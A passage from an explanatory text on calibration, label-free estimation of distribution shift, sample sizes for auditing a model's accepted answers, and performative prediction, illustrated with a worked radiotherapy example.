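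Under that assumption, the owner can estimate the new share without any labels. Suppose the filter's average forecast was 0.6 for unsafe posts, 0.1 for safe ones, and 0.2 overall. If the overall average rises to 0.275, the new share must be 35%, because 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.275. But if people have started writing unsafe posts in a new style that the filter misses, the average forecast may not rise. The owner needs fresh labels to detect this. Labeling about 350 randomly chosen posts would give the new share to within five percentage points. Without labels, the owner can only use the cautious rules described earlier.

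### Errors among the accepted answers

An escalation workflow produces labels only for the answers that reviewers see. With the three-value model, nobody checks the 500 answers at 0.95. If a new kind of question makes the model confidently wrong, the errors reach users, and the review queue looks the same as before.

A random check of the accepted answers can reveal these errors if it is large enough. Suppose the owner believes that 5% of them are wrong and wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%, the point at which using them costs as much as reviewing them. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual normal approximation gives a sample size of

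n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 150.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In a sample of 150, the owner would expect 7.5 errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one. Since errors come in whole numbers, no alarm level meets both targets exactly:

| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms at a 5% error rate | Detections at a 10% error rate |
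|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 7% | 83% |
| 13 or more | 4% | 75% |

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Fewer than 30 answers are enough to tell a 20% error rate from 5%.

The audit costs 150, but reviewers also correct the errors they find. At a 5% error rate, these corrections avoid an expected loss of 75, which halves the net cost. At 10%, they avoid an expected loss of 150, which covers the full cost. An owner who can't review 150 answers at once could check 15 from each of ten batches, but would have to wait for all ten to get the same evidence.

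The sample has to be random. If reviewers picked the accepted answers that looked most doubtful, they would find more errors but couldn't estimate the overall error rate. To measure calibration over all 1,000 answers, the owner also has to weight each of the 150 audited answers by 500/150, or about 3.3, because each stands for that many accepted answers.

Audits need careful reviewers too. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, a true error rate of 10% looks like 6%, and the audit will usually miss the rise. Hiding the model's confidence from reviewers also helps. A reviewer who sees 0.95 may approve the answer after a quick glance, and the record will then seem to confirm the model's confidence.

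### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a medical forecast can change what happens to the patient. Forecasting is called performative prediction when people's responses to the forecast affect the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that harms patients in this way and still appears accurate afterwards.

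In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to ease their symptoms, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

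Suppose there are 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing tumours. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without treatment. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with treatment and a 20% chance without it. The hospital treats patients whose forecast is above 0.5.

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model in use, recalibrated |
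|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: forecast and observed survival | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Fast-growing: forecast and observed survival | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Survivors | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model causes 100 patients to die within six months, yet its AUROC and Brier score improve because withdrawing treatment makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Only the ECE gets worse, which could alert the hospital to a problem. If the hospital responds by recalibrating the model, the ECE improves, but the same patients still go without treatment.

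A model that helps patients can look miscalibrated as a result. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 people, and their doctors prescribe a drug that halves the risk. Fifteen have heart attacks instead of 30, so the forecast seems twice as high as it should be. If the hospital recalibrates the forecast to 15% and doctors prescribe the drug only above 20%, they will stop prescribing it and the risk will return to 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that Perdomo and colleagues had earlier studied when a model's performance stabilizes after repeated retraining of this kind.

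Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. They call such models "useless for decision making". This goes too far, because a treatment can affect more than the forecast outcome. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also covers only a simple case, with one yes/no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. With more characteristics, a model could stay calibrated because harm to some patients cancelled out benefit to others with the same forecast.

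The most reliable remedy is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other changes made at the same time can distort the result. In the radiotherapy example, detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40% would take about 780 patients, half in each group, if their outcomes were independent (with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test). But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor treats 20 patients and differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in survival, the trial needs about 1,500 patients. Some of them would lose a treatment that helps them before the trial revealed the harm.

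Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. In the example, such a model would forecast survival of 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. The hospital could then see which patients to treat. But it couldn't build the model from its own records, because it had treated everyone and never observed survival without treatment.
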